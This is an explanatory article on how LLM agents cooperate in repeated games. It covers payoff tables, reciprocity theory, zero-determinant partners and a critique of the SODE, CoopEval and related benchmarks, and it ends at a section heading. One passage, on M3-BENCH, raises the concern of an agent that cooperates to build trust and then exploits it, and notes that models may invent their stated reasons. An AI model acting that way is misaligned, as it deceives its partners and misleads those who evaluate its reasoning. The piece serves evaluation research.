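# Measuring how LLM agents cooperate: direct reciprocity, reputation and group behaviour

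## Repeated games, reciprocity and how an LLM plays them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM agent is such a model connected to software that turns its output into actions, such as sending a message, placing an order or making a move in a game. When two agents work for different owners, their interests overlap only partly, so it matters whether they can cooperate. Researchers mostly study this with a few very simple games, which economists and biologists have used since the 1950s to think about people, firms and animals. The games are crude, but their theory is well developed and provides a more definite benchmark for an agent's choices than intuitions about good behaviour.

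In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde imagines agents from different companies buying services from one another, sharing resources, dividing up work and negotiating agreements, each on behalf of a user with its own goals. Whoever runs the platform where they meet may have little control over what the agents pursue. Parts of this already exist. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list work on LLM agents for business decisions, commerce between agents and financial trading. They also reviewed the hundreds of benchmarks that popular leaderboards tracked in April 2026 and found only two that dealt with multi-agent systems.

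### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose, at the same time and without talking, to cooperate or to defect. The standard payoffs are these, with the row player's points first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are T = 5 (the temptation to defect on a cooperator), R = 3 (the reward for mutual cooperation), P = 1 (the punishment for mutual defection) and S = 0 (the "sucker's payoff"). A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. For repeated play, researchers usually add the condition 2R > T + S, which holds here because 6 > 5. Without it, two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating.

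If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns more in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation, and a player who cares only about points doesn't need to predict what the partner will do. But if the partner reasons the same way, both get 1 when they could each have had 3 by cooperating.

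A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. It is the only one in the single-round game, since either player can leave mutual cooperation and go from 3 to 5, and a player who is being exploited can defect and go from 0 to 1. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good for anybody, and here both players would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated.

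### What repetition changes

Let the same two players meet again, with a *continuation probability* δ that another round follows each one. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so δ = 0.9 means ten rounds on average. Compare two ways of playing: always defect, and *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. The expected totals for the row player are:

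| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 9 |
| **Always defect** | 14 | 10 |

In a game that lasts ten rounds on average, two tit-for-tat players each get 3 points a round. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each round after that.

Defection no longer dominates. It is still the better reply to a partner who always defects, earning 10 rather than 9, but it is a poor reply to tit-for-tat, earning 14 rather than 30. The best strategy depends on the partner, which is why an agent's responsiveness is worth measuring. Repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation. Two players who always defect are still in equilibrium, and the advantage of cooperating with tit-for-tat over always defecting shrinks as δ falls, disappearing at δ = 1/2 with these payoffs.

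The uncertain ending matters because players who know which round is last should defect in every round. If both know that round ten is the last, nothing they do in it can affect later rounds, so both should defect, as in a single-round game. Since they will defect in round ten whatever happens in round nine, they should defect in round nine too, and the same argument applies to each earlier round. Game theorists call this *backward induction*.

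In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) tested whether five LLMs from 2024 and 2025 play differently when a game is repeated. One prompt described a single round and ended by ruling out any further interaction. The other described the first of "several rounds". The payoffs were the same, and each model answered each prompt 50 times.

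| Model | Cooperative answers, single round | Cooperative answers, first of several rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

The scores of four of the five models shift substantially in the direction theory predicts, while Llama's doesn't change. Llama and GPT-5 both have perfect scores in the right-hand column, but on this evidence Llama's has nothing to do with the prospect of future rounds.

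CoopEval, by Tewolde and colleagues, found a similar pattern with other models and games. Recent models nearly always defected in single-round dilemmas, with or without step-by-step reasoning. On a scale where 0 is the result of everyone defecting and 1 is the cooperative result, the average score was 0.072 in single rounds and 0.587 when the same agents met repeatedly. Repetition therefore raised scores considerably, but they remained far below what equilibrium theory allows.

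### Direct and indirect reciprocity

*Direct reciprocity* means cooperating with a partner according to how that partner has treated you. A supplier relies on it when giving good service to keep a regular customer. *Indirect reciprocity* means cooperating with someone according to how they have treated others. For example, a seller relies on it when giving good service to a one-time buyer because the buyer will leave a public rating.

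Both terms come from evolutionary biology, where the puzzle is how helping can survive natural selection. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, starts from a cooperator who pays a cost c so that somebody else receives a larger benefit b. In a mixed population without any further structure, defectors do better on average than cooperators, so selection removes the cooperators, even though a population made up entirely of cooperators would have the highest average fitness. Something has to tilt the balance. Nowak describes five candidates and derives a simple condition for each:

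| Mechanism | What makes helping pay | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | The recipient shares the helper's genes | relatedness > c/b |
| Direct reciprocity | The same two individuals meet again | δ > c/b |
| Indirect reciprocity | Others find out how the helper behaved | q > c/b, where q is the probability of knowing someone's reputation |
| Network reciprocity | Cooperators cluster and help their neighbours | b/c > average number of neighbours |
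| Group selection | Groups of cooperators grow and split faster | b/c > 1 + n/m, with maximum group size n and m groups |

(A warning about notation: Nowak writes w for the continuation probability, while Pal and colleagues use w for the probability that the game *stops*. The symbol δ always means continuation here.)

These conditions are based on the *donation game*, in which a player can either give up c so that the other player gains b, or do nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, each player ends up with 3 − 1 = 2 if both help. If only one helps, the helper has −1 and the other has 3. If neither helps, both have 0. In Nowak's general form, the four payoffs are b − c, −c, b and 0, which make a prisoner's dilemma whenever b > c > 0. In studies of reputation, the game is usually one-sided. A donor decides whether to help a recipient, the two may never meet again, and onlookers tell others what they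 saw.

Two tit-for-tat players each earn b − c in every round, for an expected total of (b − c)/(1 − δ). A player who always defects against tit-for-tat earns b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat therefore earns more exactly when δ > c/b, which is the condition for direct reciprocity. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/3. At δ = 0.5 the cooperator expects 4 points and the defector 3, while at δ = 0.2 the cooperator expects 2.5 and the defector still gets 3.

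Indirect reciprocity can be modelled with a population whose members help everyone except those they know to be defectors. A member who both gives and receives help nets b − c. A lone defector gives no help and receives it only from members who don't know its reputation, so it expects b(1 − q), where q is the probability that a member knows. Cooperating does better when q > c/b. With the same numbers and q = 0.5, a cooperator nets 2 points and a defector 1.5. The calculation assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as bad conduct. A fuller model specifies this with a *social norm*, the rule that determines which actions make a reputation good or bad.

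These are conditions for cooperation to hold out against a few defectors. Nowak notes that the reciprocity conditions become somewhat stricter under more demanding tests of evolutionary success. The conditions don't carry over directly to the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, which is not a donation game because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 point against a defector, so no single number can serve as the cost c. CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, is a donation game, since cooperating always costs 1 point and gives the partner 2.

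*SODE* (Social Dynamics Evaluation; Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a recent test for LLMs, takes its structure from Nowak's list. It scores agents on direct reciprocity, indirect reciprocity and "group dynamics". The group dynamics part measures whether agents keep cooperating in a small society where some members are more cooperative than others. This differs from Nowak's group selection because SODE has no groups that grow, split or die out.

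### The public goods game

Cooperation in groups can be studied with a *public goods game*, in which each member decides whether to contribute to a common pot. The pot is multiplied and shared equally among all members, including those who didn't contribute. Tewolde and colleagues use a three-player version with the same payoffs as if each player started with 1 point and the pot were multiplied by 1.5. If all three contribute, the pot grows from 3 points to 4.5 and each gets 1.5. If one player holds back, the pot grows from 2 to 3 and each gets 1, so the two contributors end with 1 point and the one who held back ends with 2.

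Each point contributed returns only half a point to the person who gave it, so keeping the point is the dominant choice. If everyone keeps it, all three stay at 1. The dilemma appears whenever the multiplier is larger than 1 but smaller than the number of players. Unlike in the two-player game, a player who stops contributing to punish a free-rider takes just as much away from the members who did contribute.

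### The classic strategies

A strategy for a repeated game says what to do after every possible history. Many well-known ones need only the last round. Here C is cooperate and D is defect, and in each two-letter heading the player's own move comes first:

| Strategy | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D |
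| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C |

*Grim trigger* cooperates until the first defection, then defects in every round after that. *Win-stay lose-shift* repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3, and switches if it earned 1 or 0. Replacing these fixed responses with probabilities of cooperating gives the general family of *memory-one strategies*. This family includes the *zero-determinant strategies*, which force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs.

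The four strategies that open with C behave identically until someone defects. Their differences show when two players with the same strategy have been cooperating and one defects by accident. Two tit-for-tat players then take turns defecting, each punishing the other's last defection, and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Two grim-trigger players end up earning 1 point a round for the rest of the game. With win-stay lose-shift, the player who slipped earned 5 and so defects again, while the other earned 0 and switches to defecting. Both then earn 1 and switch to cooperating, so cooperation resumes two rounds after the slip. The same strategy does badly against a partner who always defects, because it cooperates every second round and earns 0 each time.

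Nowak's summary of the theory fits this pattern. Tit-for-tat is good at starting cooperation among defectors, and win-stay lose-shift is better at maintaining it afterwards. *Generous tit-for-tat*, which lets some defections go unpunished, comes between the two.

Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Contestants sent in programs, and every program played every other, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both the first tournament, which had 14 entries, and the second, which had 63. Axelrod credited its success to its being nice (it never defects first), quick to retaliate, forgiving, free of envy and simple. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used the surviving Fortran code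 to replay the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat came first in about 63 percent of the runs, and an entry by Otto Borufsen, a more elaborate relative of tit-for-tat, in about 31 percent. When they added newer strategies, they found that the original field had been especially favourable to tit-for-tat. The tournaments are therefore good evidence that a cooperative, retaliating, forgiving strategy can do well among many others, but not that tit-for-tat is the best way to play.

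### How an LLM plays a round

No board or screen is involved. An ordinary program runs the game and exchanges text with the model. In Jung and colleagues' two-player setup, a round goes like this:

1. The program writes a prompt. It contains the number of rounds, one sentence for each of the four possible outcomes with its points, the goal of maximizing the total score, and two lists with the past moves of both players.
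2. The model returns a short piece of structured text with two fields, one for its reasoning and one for its choice, which must be "C" or "D".
3. The program reads the choice, gets the co-player's move (from another model, or from a few lines of code that implement a fixed strategy) and works out the points.
4. It adds both moves to the lists and writes the next prompt.

In a setup like this, the model carries nothing over from one call to the next. Its only information about its partner comes from the prompt, so the experimenter decides how much memory the agent has. SODE's prompt contains all earlier moves of the current match. Pal and colleagues showed only the previous round in their main experiment, but they supplied the full record, with the points for each round, when models played ten-round matches against one another.

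Prompt wording can also affect cooperation. Pal and colleagues called the options L and R and avoided the usual language of the prisoner's dilemma, whereas SODE uses the textbook letters C and D. A stated goal can have an even larger effect. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", first-round cooperation fell to 0 of 50 for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, but stayed at 50 of 50 for GPT-5 and Llama. SODE's standard prompt includes a similar goal, though for the total over the whole match. Cooperation rates from the two studies therefore can't be compared directly.

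The same prompt can also produce different answers, because models usually pick their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Pal and colleagues set it to zero for every model except GPT-5, but Gemini's answers in the first round still split 41 to 9. They asked each question repeatedly because of this variation. Fifty answers are enough to distinguish a model that nearly always cooperates from one that cooperates half the time, but too few to detect small differences. By Pal and colleagues' error margins, a model that cooperates 50 times out of 50 could have a true cooperation rate as low as about 93 percent.

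### Instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Developers train a raw language model further to make it a usable assistant. An *instruction-tuned model* has learned, largely from human judgements of its answers, to follow requests and reply directly. A *reasoning model* has learned to work through a problem at length before it answers. Jung and colleagues compare two small instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-it) with three small reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1).

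Both groups received the same rules and history but different instructions for answering. The reasoning models had to write a block of thinking, of up to 60 lines, before the structured answer. The instruction-tuned models could write only the answer, which included a reasoning field of under 100 words. Because that field comes before the choice, these models could still reason a little before choosing. The comparison therefore mixes at least two differences, in how developers trained the models and in how much room each had to think. It also mixes models from different makers, with different training data. CoopEval includes a more controlled comparison, in which Tewolde and colleagues ran the same Gemini model with reasoning switched on and with it switched off. In single-round dilemmas, the model mostly defected either way.

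## Why average payoff does not reveal the strategy

The simplest way to grade an agent in a repeated game is to average its points. Suppose two agents each play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 against many partners, and both average 3 points a round. One cooperated with partners who cooperated back. The other defected in every round, in a pool where half the partners always cooperated and half always defected, so it earned 5 points a round from the first half and 1 from the second.

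The cooperator's partners also average 3 points, while the defector's partners get 0 or 1 and average 0.5. A company choosing an agent to deal with its suppliers would want to know which one it was getting. In this case it could tell them apart by counting cooperative choices, since one agent always cooperates and the other never does.

### Three strategies with the same score

Against a copy of itself, each of always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger cooperates in every round and earns 3 points a round, so neither the number of cooperative moves nor the average payoff distinguishes them. The table shows point totals over ten rounds in that case and in two others. In the slip column, one player defects by accident in round 5, and that player's total is listed first. In the last column, the partner defects in every round.

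| Strategy | With a copy, no slip | With a copy, one slip | With a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30, 30 | 32, 27 | 0, 50 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30, 30 | 27, 27 | 9, 14 |
| Grim trigger | 30, 30 | 22, 17 | 9, 14 |

In all three pairs, each player earns 12 points in the first four rounds. In round 5, the player who slips gets 5 points and the other gets 0. Two unconditional cooperators then go back to cooperating and earn 3 points each per round. Two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, so each gets 5 points in three of the last six rounds and 0 in the other three. Two grim-trigger players both defect from round 6 onwards and earn 1 point each per round.

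(The grim-trigger row follows the definition that Pal and colleagues use, in which a player's own defection also sets off the trigger. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, define a version that reacts only to the opponent's defections. The player who slipped then cooperates once more in round 6, and both players finish with 21.)

The constant defector separates always cooperate from the other two strategies, but it can't separate tit-for-tat from grim trigger, because it never returns to cooperation and both strategies therefore keep defecting after round 1. A partner that defects only in round 5 would separate them. Tit-for-tat punishes that partner once and earns 29 points. Grim trigger defects for the remaining five rounds and earns 37, because this partner never retaliates. Grim trigger therefore earns the most of the three strategies here, although it earns the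 least when each strategy plays a copy of itself and one copy slips.

### Why the cooperation rate fails too

In Pal and colleagues' experiments, five models played one another and themselves, 15 games in all, with a prompt that promised at least ten rounds. Every model cooperated in every round, so all five had a cooperation rate of 100 percent and averaged 3 points a round. But when the researchers asked each model separately how it would respond to each possible previous round, the answers differed. GPT-4o's answers matched grim trigger, while Claude's answers were to defect only after its partner had exploited it. If the models stuck to those answers, one accidental defection between two copies of GPT-4o would end cooperation for good, while two copies of Claude would take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round. The 15 games could not reveal this difference because no model defected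 in them.

Middling rates are just as ambiguous. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five commercial models play ten-round games against copies of themselves, with all the payoffs multiplied by various constants. Depending on the constant, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 37 to 45 percent of its choices and Qwen3 235B in 40 to 49 percent, which looks like much the same behaviour. The researchers then checked each player's ten moves against four textbook rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. At all but the smallest payoffs, exactly one rule fitted the whole record in 3.5 percent of Claude's games and 53.6 percent of Qwen's. Qwen tended to cooperate throughout one game and defect throughout another, whereas Claude mixed the two within a game. (Much of Qwen's switching went with a line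 in the prompt that called the player cooperative or selfish. Oddly, Qwen cooperated far more when the line said "selfish".)

Even a complete log may not be enough to identify the strategy that produced it. Han and colleagues point out that several rules often prescribe the same moves over ten rounds, and most of their games fitted none of the four rules exactly. They therefore report which rule a log resembles, without claiming to have identified the strategy.

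An overall cooperation rate can also hide whether agents cooperate more or less when conditions change. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares several models with people over 100 rounds, with either a fixed partner or changing partners. The models generally cooperated more than people did. But people cooperated more with a fixed partner than with changing ones, as direct reciprocity would suggest, while the models cooperated slightly less. The comparison has no significance tests, so this small drop may be noise. The more interesting result is that the models did not cooperate more with a fixed partner, which a single average over both conditions would not show.

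### Why a score depends on the pool

In a game where interests partly conflict, a strategy's score depends on the other players, so the same strategy can come first in one pool of players and last in another. This differs from a mathematics exam, where an answer is right or wrong regardless of who else takes the exam.

In another example with ten-round matches, a share *p* of the partners always cooperate and the rest play tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player earns 30 points against either kind. A player who always defects earns 50 against an unconditional cooperator and 14 against tit-for-tat, for an average of 14 + 36*p*. The defector scores higher when *p* exceeds 4/9. Although neither strategy changes, tit-for-tat leads by 30 to 28.4 when 40 percent of the partners are unconditional cooperators and trails by 30 to 32 when 50 percent are.

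A strategy's cooperation rate also depends on its partner. Over ten rounds, tit-for-tat cooperates 100 percent of the time with an unconditional cooperator and 10 percent with a constant defector.

Tewolde and colleagues, who score LLMs in CoopEval, write that performance in such games can only be measured relative to a population. In one of their simulations, a model fell from second-best to second-worst as the population changed. Similarly, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalysed Axelrod's first tournament in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* and found that tit-for-tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the criterion for winning and the exact payoffs.

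### Four ways to look beneath the score

The most common remedy is to have every model play against the same fixed, programmed partners, so that any difference in the results comes from the models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses 13 such partners for its cooperation games. They range from "always cooperate" to "gradual", which answers defections with longer and longer runs of punishment. The choice of partners limits what a test can find, as the constant defector showed. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* criticises hand-picking opponents, particularly the assumption that variants of tit-for-tat are enough.

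How to interpret an average payoff also depends on whether the partner reacts to the model's moves. Fontana and colleagues had three older models play 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a set probability. This shows how a model responds to more or less hostile opponents. But a random opponent's next move doesn't depend on what the model does, so defecting in every round earns the most, whatever the probability. A model that cooperates with a mostly friendly random opponent may be applying a sensible rule for partners who respond, but it earns fewer points than it would by defecting.

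A more direct method is to ask for a move after every possible history, as Pal and colleagues did. This covers situations that might never come up in play, such as what a model does after exploiting its partner. But the number of questions grows quickly with the number of rounds considered. If only the last round counts, five questions are enough, one for the opening move and one for each of the four outcomes. Two rounds of memory require 21. Covering every possible history in a ten-round game would take 349,525. The method is therefore practical only for short memories. A model with the whole match in its prompt may not behave as its answers about a single round suggest.

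Neither method covers first meetings between strangers, where an agent has no shared history to respond to and tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always cooperate all make the same opening move. To test whether an agent uses what others report, the experimenter can keep the payoffs fixed and change only the stranger's record. In a related test, the experimenter tells the agent whether its own choice will become public.

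Finally, the experimenter can vary who is in the group, which can reveal effects that a two-player match can't. An agent that cooperates reliably in a group of cooperators may stop when some members defect, and an agent that usually defects may start cooperating when a few reliable cooperators join.

All four methods rely on agents' choices. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, also use the text that agents produce. They worry about an agent that cooperates for several rounds to exploit the trust later, because its cooperation rate could easily be mistaken for goodwill. They ran 11 LLMs through 24 games and used an LLM to grade the reasons each one gave for its moves and to label the messages it sent. (Claude Opus 4.5, which graded the reasons, was also one of the 11.) Reading the reasons can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. But Fontana and colleagues warn that a model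 may make up its explanation after the fact, and that the explanation may be unreliable if the model misunderstood the rules. Stated reasons can suggest what to look for in a behavioural test, but they are weak evidence without one.

### How SODE combines three of them

SODE, the test that Jung and colleagues published in May 2026, starts from the same complaint about outcome scores. They want to know whether LLM agents show the habits that sustain cooperation among people or merely pursue short-term points. The test has three parts:

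- For direct reciprocity, the agent plays 30-round matches against four programmed partners, two generous and two extortionate, with 50 matches for each.
- For indirect reciprocity, it makes 1,010 single-round decisions about strangers, nearly all of them with a public score and a short record of past moves.
- For group dynamics, five copies of one model play ten-round matches with one another, and a prompt turns none, two or all of them into especially persistent cooperators.

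SODE therefore uses fixed partners, reputation and group membership. It doesn't ask for a move after every possible history.

Jung and colleagues are too sweeping when they describe earlier work as mostly concerned with average scores and win rates, citing Fontana and colleagues as an example. That paper, *Nicer Than Humans*, measures how often a model is the first to defect, how often it retaliates and how readily it forgives, and it estimates which known strategies fit the model's play. Pal and colleagues also went beyond outcomes, some months before SODE. SODE's contribution is to combine its three parts, using the same models and payoffs in each.

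The five models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. They have between 7 and 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small compared with the models behind commercial assistants. The payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. The general instruction is to make choices "that seem reasonable to you". In the repeated games, the prompt also states that the game "will last exactly" a given number of rounds and gives the goal as "Maximize your total score over the episode."

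The goal in this prompt favours defection in some models, as Pal and colleagues found with a similar sentence. The model also knows which round is last, and it earns more by defecting in that round whatever its partner does. Perfect cooperation is therefore not the best answer to the prompt. SODE's standard is resemblance to human cooperation, and people also tend to stop cooperating when they know the game is about to end.

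Jung and colleagues set the temperature to 0.6, which makes the models' answers partly random. Repeated matches average out much of this randomness, but it is still harder to tell whether a model is following a mixed strategy or its answers vary only because of the temperature.

### Three reasoning models against two others

Jung and colleagues mainly conclude that reasoning models respond more to their partners and to reputation, and that instruction-tuned models are easier to exploit. The evidence for these generalisations is thin, because they tested only three reasoning models and two instruction-tuned ones. There are ten ways to pick three models out of five, so if the labels meant nothing, all three reasoning models would still score above both of the others one time in ten. Thousands of extra rounds would measure these five models more precisely, but wouldn't show whether other models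 of each type behave the same way.

The reasoning and instruction-tuned models don't separate cleanly on regime discrimination, which is the cooperation rate with generous partners minus the rate with extortionate ones. The reasoning models average +0.29 and the instruction-tuned models −0.03. But the individual reasoning models score +0.53 (Qwen), +0.33 (DeepSeek) and +0.02 (Olmo), and Gemma, an instruction-tuned model, scores +0.07, higher than Olmo.

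Jung and colleagues also give group labels to some results that come from a single model. They report +0.80 for reasoning models after adding a reminder to think about the whole game, but they ran that condition only on Qwen. Compared with Qwen's own +0.53 without the reminder, the gain is 0.27, about half as large as the group figures suggest.

In SODE, no maker has a model in both groups, which further complicates the comparison. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports that cooperation differs between makers and between model generations. The reasoning models also aren't fully independent of one another, since the DeepSeek model is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1.

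Tewolde and colleagues compared one Gemini model with and without reasoning, which avoids mixing models from different developers. In repeated games, the model scored 0.627 with reasoning and 0.650 without on the CoopEval scale, where 1 is the cooperative result. The difference is well within the margin of error, but these scores measure payoff, so the two versions could still be playing different strategies.

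## Testing whether an agent adapts to its partner

An agent that practises direct reciprocity should treat a fair partner differently from an exploitative one. To test this, researchers can keep the game and the prompt the same and change only the partner. Comparing a partner who always cooperates with one who always defects is a poor test, because defecting in every round gives the agent its highest score against both. A better test uses two partners who both respond to the agent's moves and reward cooperation, but split the gains differently. Jung and colleagues built SODE's partner test from a family of strategies with these properties.

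### Partners that fix the split

The family consists of the zero-determinant (ZD) strategies. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered them and proved that the fixed linear relation between the two players' payoffs holds whatever the other player does. An extortionate strategy enforces

partner's payoff − 1 = χ × (agent's payoff − 1)

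Here the "partner" is the player using the ZD strategy, 1 is the payoff for mutual defection, and χ (the Greek letter chi) is the extortion factor. With χ = 3, the partner gains three points above the mutual-defection level for every point the agent gains. A generous ZD strategy replaces 1 with 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation:

partner's payoff − 3 = χ × (agent's payoff − 3)

Neither player can average more than 3 under this second equation. If either player sometimes defects, both average less than 3, and the generous partner's shortfall is χ times the agent's.

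Press and Dyson prove the result with a determinant that the ZD player can set to zero, hence the name. There is also a shorter argument. Write down 1 for each round in which the partner cooperates and 0 for each round in which it defects. This number changes from round to round, but over a long match the changes must average out to almost nothing, because the number can never leave the range from 0 to 1. Now suppose the partner chooses its chances of cooperating so that, after every outcome, the expected change equals a small constant φ times this quantity:

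(partner's points − 1) − χ × (agent's points − 1)

The changes average zero, so the quantity must also average zero, which is the extortion equation. The argument doesn't use the agent's strategy.

SODE's strong extortioner has χ = 3 and φ = 1/13. The table shows how to calculate its chances of cooperating. As elsewhere in this section, the agent's move comes first in each pair, so CD means that the agent cooperated and the partner defected.

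| Last round | Agent's points | Partner's points | Quantity | Divided by 13 | Partner's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 3 | 3 | 2 − 6 = −4 | −0.308 | 1 − 0.308 = 0.692 |
| CD | 0 | 5 | 4 + 3 = 7 | +0.538 | 0 + 0.538 = 0.538 |
| DC | 5 | 0 | −1 − 12 = −13 | −1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| DD | 1 | 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The other three partners follow in the same way, with χ = 1.5 for the mild versions and 3 in place of 1 for the generous ones:

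| Partner | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion (χ = 3) | 0 | 0.692 | 0.538 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild extortion (χ = 1.5) | 0 | 0.857 | 0.786 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild generosity (χ = 1.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.077 | 0.154 |
| Strong generosity (χ = 3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.182 | 0.364 |

(Jung and colleagues put the partner's move first when they list these chances and the agent's move first when they define their scores. Anyone who compares the two needs to swap the CD and DC columns.)

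The extortioners open with a defection, never cooperate after the agent has defected, and sometimes defect after it has cooperated. The generous partners open with cooperation, never defect when the agent has just cooperated, and sometimes cooperate after it has defected. Tit-for-tat is the borderline case with χ = 1, where both players end up with the same payoff.

These equations are exact only in an endless match. In SODE's 30 rounds, the quantity for the strong extortioner can average as much as 13/30, or about 0.43 points, instead of zero. Press and Dyson also prove that remembering more than the last round doesn't raise the other player's long-run payoff. An LLM with the whole match in its prompt therefore faces the same constraint as a player who remembers only one round.

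### Two scores and what known strategies get

SODE's first score is *regime discrimination*:

Δ_reg = cooperation rate (generous) − cooperation rate (extortionate)

The second, the *conditional cooperation drop*, compares what the agent does after two different rounds:

ρ_drop = cooperation rate after CC − cooperation rate after CD

An agent that cooperates 90 percent of the time after mutual cooperation and 30 percent of the time after being exploited has a ρ_drop of 0.6. Both scores run from −1 to 1. To help readers judge what counts as a high score, the next table gives the expected results of familiar strategies over 30 rounds, averaged over the two partners of each kind.

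| Strategy | Cooperation with generous partners | Cooperation with extortioners | Δ_reg | ρ_drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 100% | 3% | 0.97 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 11% | 0.89 | 1 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 100% | 39% | 0.61 | 1 |
| Always cooperate | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Always defect | 0% | 0% | 0 | undefined |

Grim trigger, the least forgiving strategy in the table, has the highest Δ_reg because it stops cooperating with an extortioner after one round. Tit-for-tat takes a little longer because it and the strong extortioner alternate between exploiting each other until the extortioner happens to defect twice in a row, after which neither cooperates again. ρ_drop doesn't distinguish between the first three strategies, since all of them cooperate after CC and defect after CD. It measures whether the agent retaliates, but not whether it ever returns to cooperating.

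A Δ_reg of zero is also ambiguous. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can score zero by cooperating with everyone or by defecting against everyone, so a reader needs the two underlying rates as well as the difference.

Jung and colleagues describe ρ_drop as the response to betrayal, but the score counts betrayal and punishment in the same way. Their description fits the extortioners. A generous partner, however, never defects on an agent that cooperated in the previous round, so a CD round with such a partner always follows a defection by the agent. An agent that defects, then cooperates and gets punished, has not been betrayed in any ordinary sense, and patience would be the better response.

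*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* justifies programmed partners on the ground that their behaviour is identical for every model, but only the rule is identical, and the partner's moves depend on what the model does. Two models can therefore face the same extortioner and have very different histories, one with many CC and CD rounds and the other with almost only DD. The overall cooperation rates still compare how the models deal with the same partner, but the conditional rates may be based on far more observations for one model than for another.

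### Why the best reply scores zero

The long-run payoffs per round for an agent that always cooperates and for one that always defects are as follows, with the agent's payoff first:

| Partner | Agent always cooperates | Agent always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 1.91, 3.73 | 1, 1 |
| Mild extortion | 2.54, 3.31 | 1, 1 |
| Mild generosity | 3, 3 | 1.57, 0.86 |
| Strong generosity | 3, 3 | 2.23, 0.69 |

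The first entry is easy to check. If the agent always cooperates, the strong extortioner cooperates with probability 0.692 after it has cooperated and 0.538 after it has defected, so in the long run it cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. The agent gets 3 points in those rounds and 0 in the rest, an average of 21/11, or 1.91. The extortioner averages 41/11, or 3.73. Its average exceeds 1 by three times as much as the agent's does, as it should under the equation.

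Cooperation earns more than defection against all four partners, including the extortioners, which take the larger share of the gains from cooperation but still leave the agent some. In SODE's 30 rounds, an unconditional cooperator earns about 55 points on average against the strong extortioner, compared with about 32 for tit-for-tat and 30 for a constant defector. The best plan against any of the four partners is to cooperate for 29 rounds and defect in the last, and this plan has a Δ_reg of zero.

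In SODE, Jung and colleagues call it "passive compliance" when a model keeps cooperating with an exploitative partner, and they treat it as a failure. But the prompt tells the model to maximize its total score, and complying does that when the partner never changes its strategy. An agent gets a high Δ_reg by refusing a deal that would have earned it more points, so Δ_reg measures human-like refusal rather than skill at the game.

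SODE's prompt mentions only a randomly assigned "co-player", not that this partner is a fixed program. It might be reasonable for an agent to resist if its moves could lead the co-player to change its strategy, and the experiments on people help to show when that is realistic.

### How people treat extortioners

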